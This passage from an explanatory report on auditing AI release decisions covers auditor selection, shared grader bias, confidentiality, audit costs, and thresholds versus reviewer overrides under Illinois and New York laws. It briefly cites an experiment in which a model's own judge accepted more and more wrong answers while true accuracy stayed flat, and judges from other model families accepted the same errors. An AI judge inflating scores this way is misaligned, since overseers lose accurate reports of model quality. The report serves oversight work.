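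The Illinois General Assembly lets each developer choose its auditor every year. Even if payment never depends on the result, a developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, so lenient firms will tend to win more work. Assigning auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would remove this pressure to be lenient, though a company might get an auditor who knows little about its systems.

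An auditor can also be financially independent and still repeat the developer's mistakes. Suppose the developer's grader has a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that adds b points to a system's score. If the auditor's grader shares a fraction λ of this bias, then on average

audited gain − true gain = λ × (b of the new system − b of the old one)

If the bias adds 2 points to the incumbent's score and 8 to the candidate's, and half of that bias carries over into the audit (λ = 0.5), the audit overstates the gain by 3 points. Chen and colleagues derive this result and cite an experiment in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so an auditor can't make λ zero just by using another company's model. The auditor needs a check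 whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as running the code or asking experts whose agreement has been measured.

Confidentiality matters more for a rule audit than for a model audit, because a decision log can reveal training methods and unreleased products. The Illinois law lets developers keep the material on their own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what they removed and why. The law exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests.

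A company could publish much of what outsiders need without revealing a training method or a test case: the number of candidates, the number of times it used each test set, and the number of threshold changes and overrides. In the invented release, these figures (24 candidates, 24 uses, one threshold change and one override) would have given readers reason to treat the 3-point gain with caution.

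The cost of an audit depends on what the auditor has to repeat. Keeping a log is cheap if the test software writes most of it, and rescoring stored answers takes little computing. Fresh test cases cost more because experts have to write and check them. Full training runs cost the most, which is probably one reason 73% of the papers in the survey reported a single run or did not give the number. In Illinois the developer pays for the audit, and the revenue threshold exempts small companies. New York's centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital, and California will charge auditors a registration fee that can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the programme.

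### Fixed thresholds or discretion

An auditor can easily check whether a candidate met a fixed threshold, such as the limit that the company set on 2 March, but discretionary decisions are much harder to audit. For example, outsiders can do little to check OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches based on testers' impressions unless they can see what testers recorded and what happened next.

A threshold can cover only what someone thought to measure. Under a rule with no discretion, the Copilot teams would have had to release the early candidate that misplaced its code, because it had passed the user trial. A threshold can also block a good model because of a faulty test, as the audits of SWE-bench showed.

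A developer has little reason to hold back a passing candidate without cause, because it would lose time and perhaps revenue, but it has a commercial incentive to release a failing one. The developer could therefore let reviewers block a candidate on judgement alone, but require a written reason and a second signature before anyone releases one that failed. This would prevent the release of some good models, particularly if reviewers fear blame for a bad release more than they fear delay.

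A log of overrides lets an auditor see how a company uses its discretion. If reviewers were equally likely to override in either direction, there would be about a 1% chance that at least nine of ten overrides favoured release. Such a record could still arise without bias if far more candidates narrowly failed than narrowly passed. A better check is to compare the faults users later found in models released by override with those in models that passed. If the models released by override did no worse, the reviewers' judgement was probably sound and the thresholds may be too strict.

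Thresholds also have to change as models and tests do. The Illinois and New York laws let developers set and revise their own thresholds, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The justification can therefore appear after the company has released a model under the new threshold. Publishing it before the release would let outsiders object in time. An auditor could also ask the company to score the last few candidates under both the old and new thresholds to show whether the change altered any decision, as it did in the invented release.
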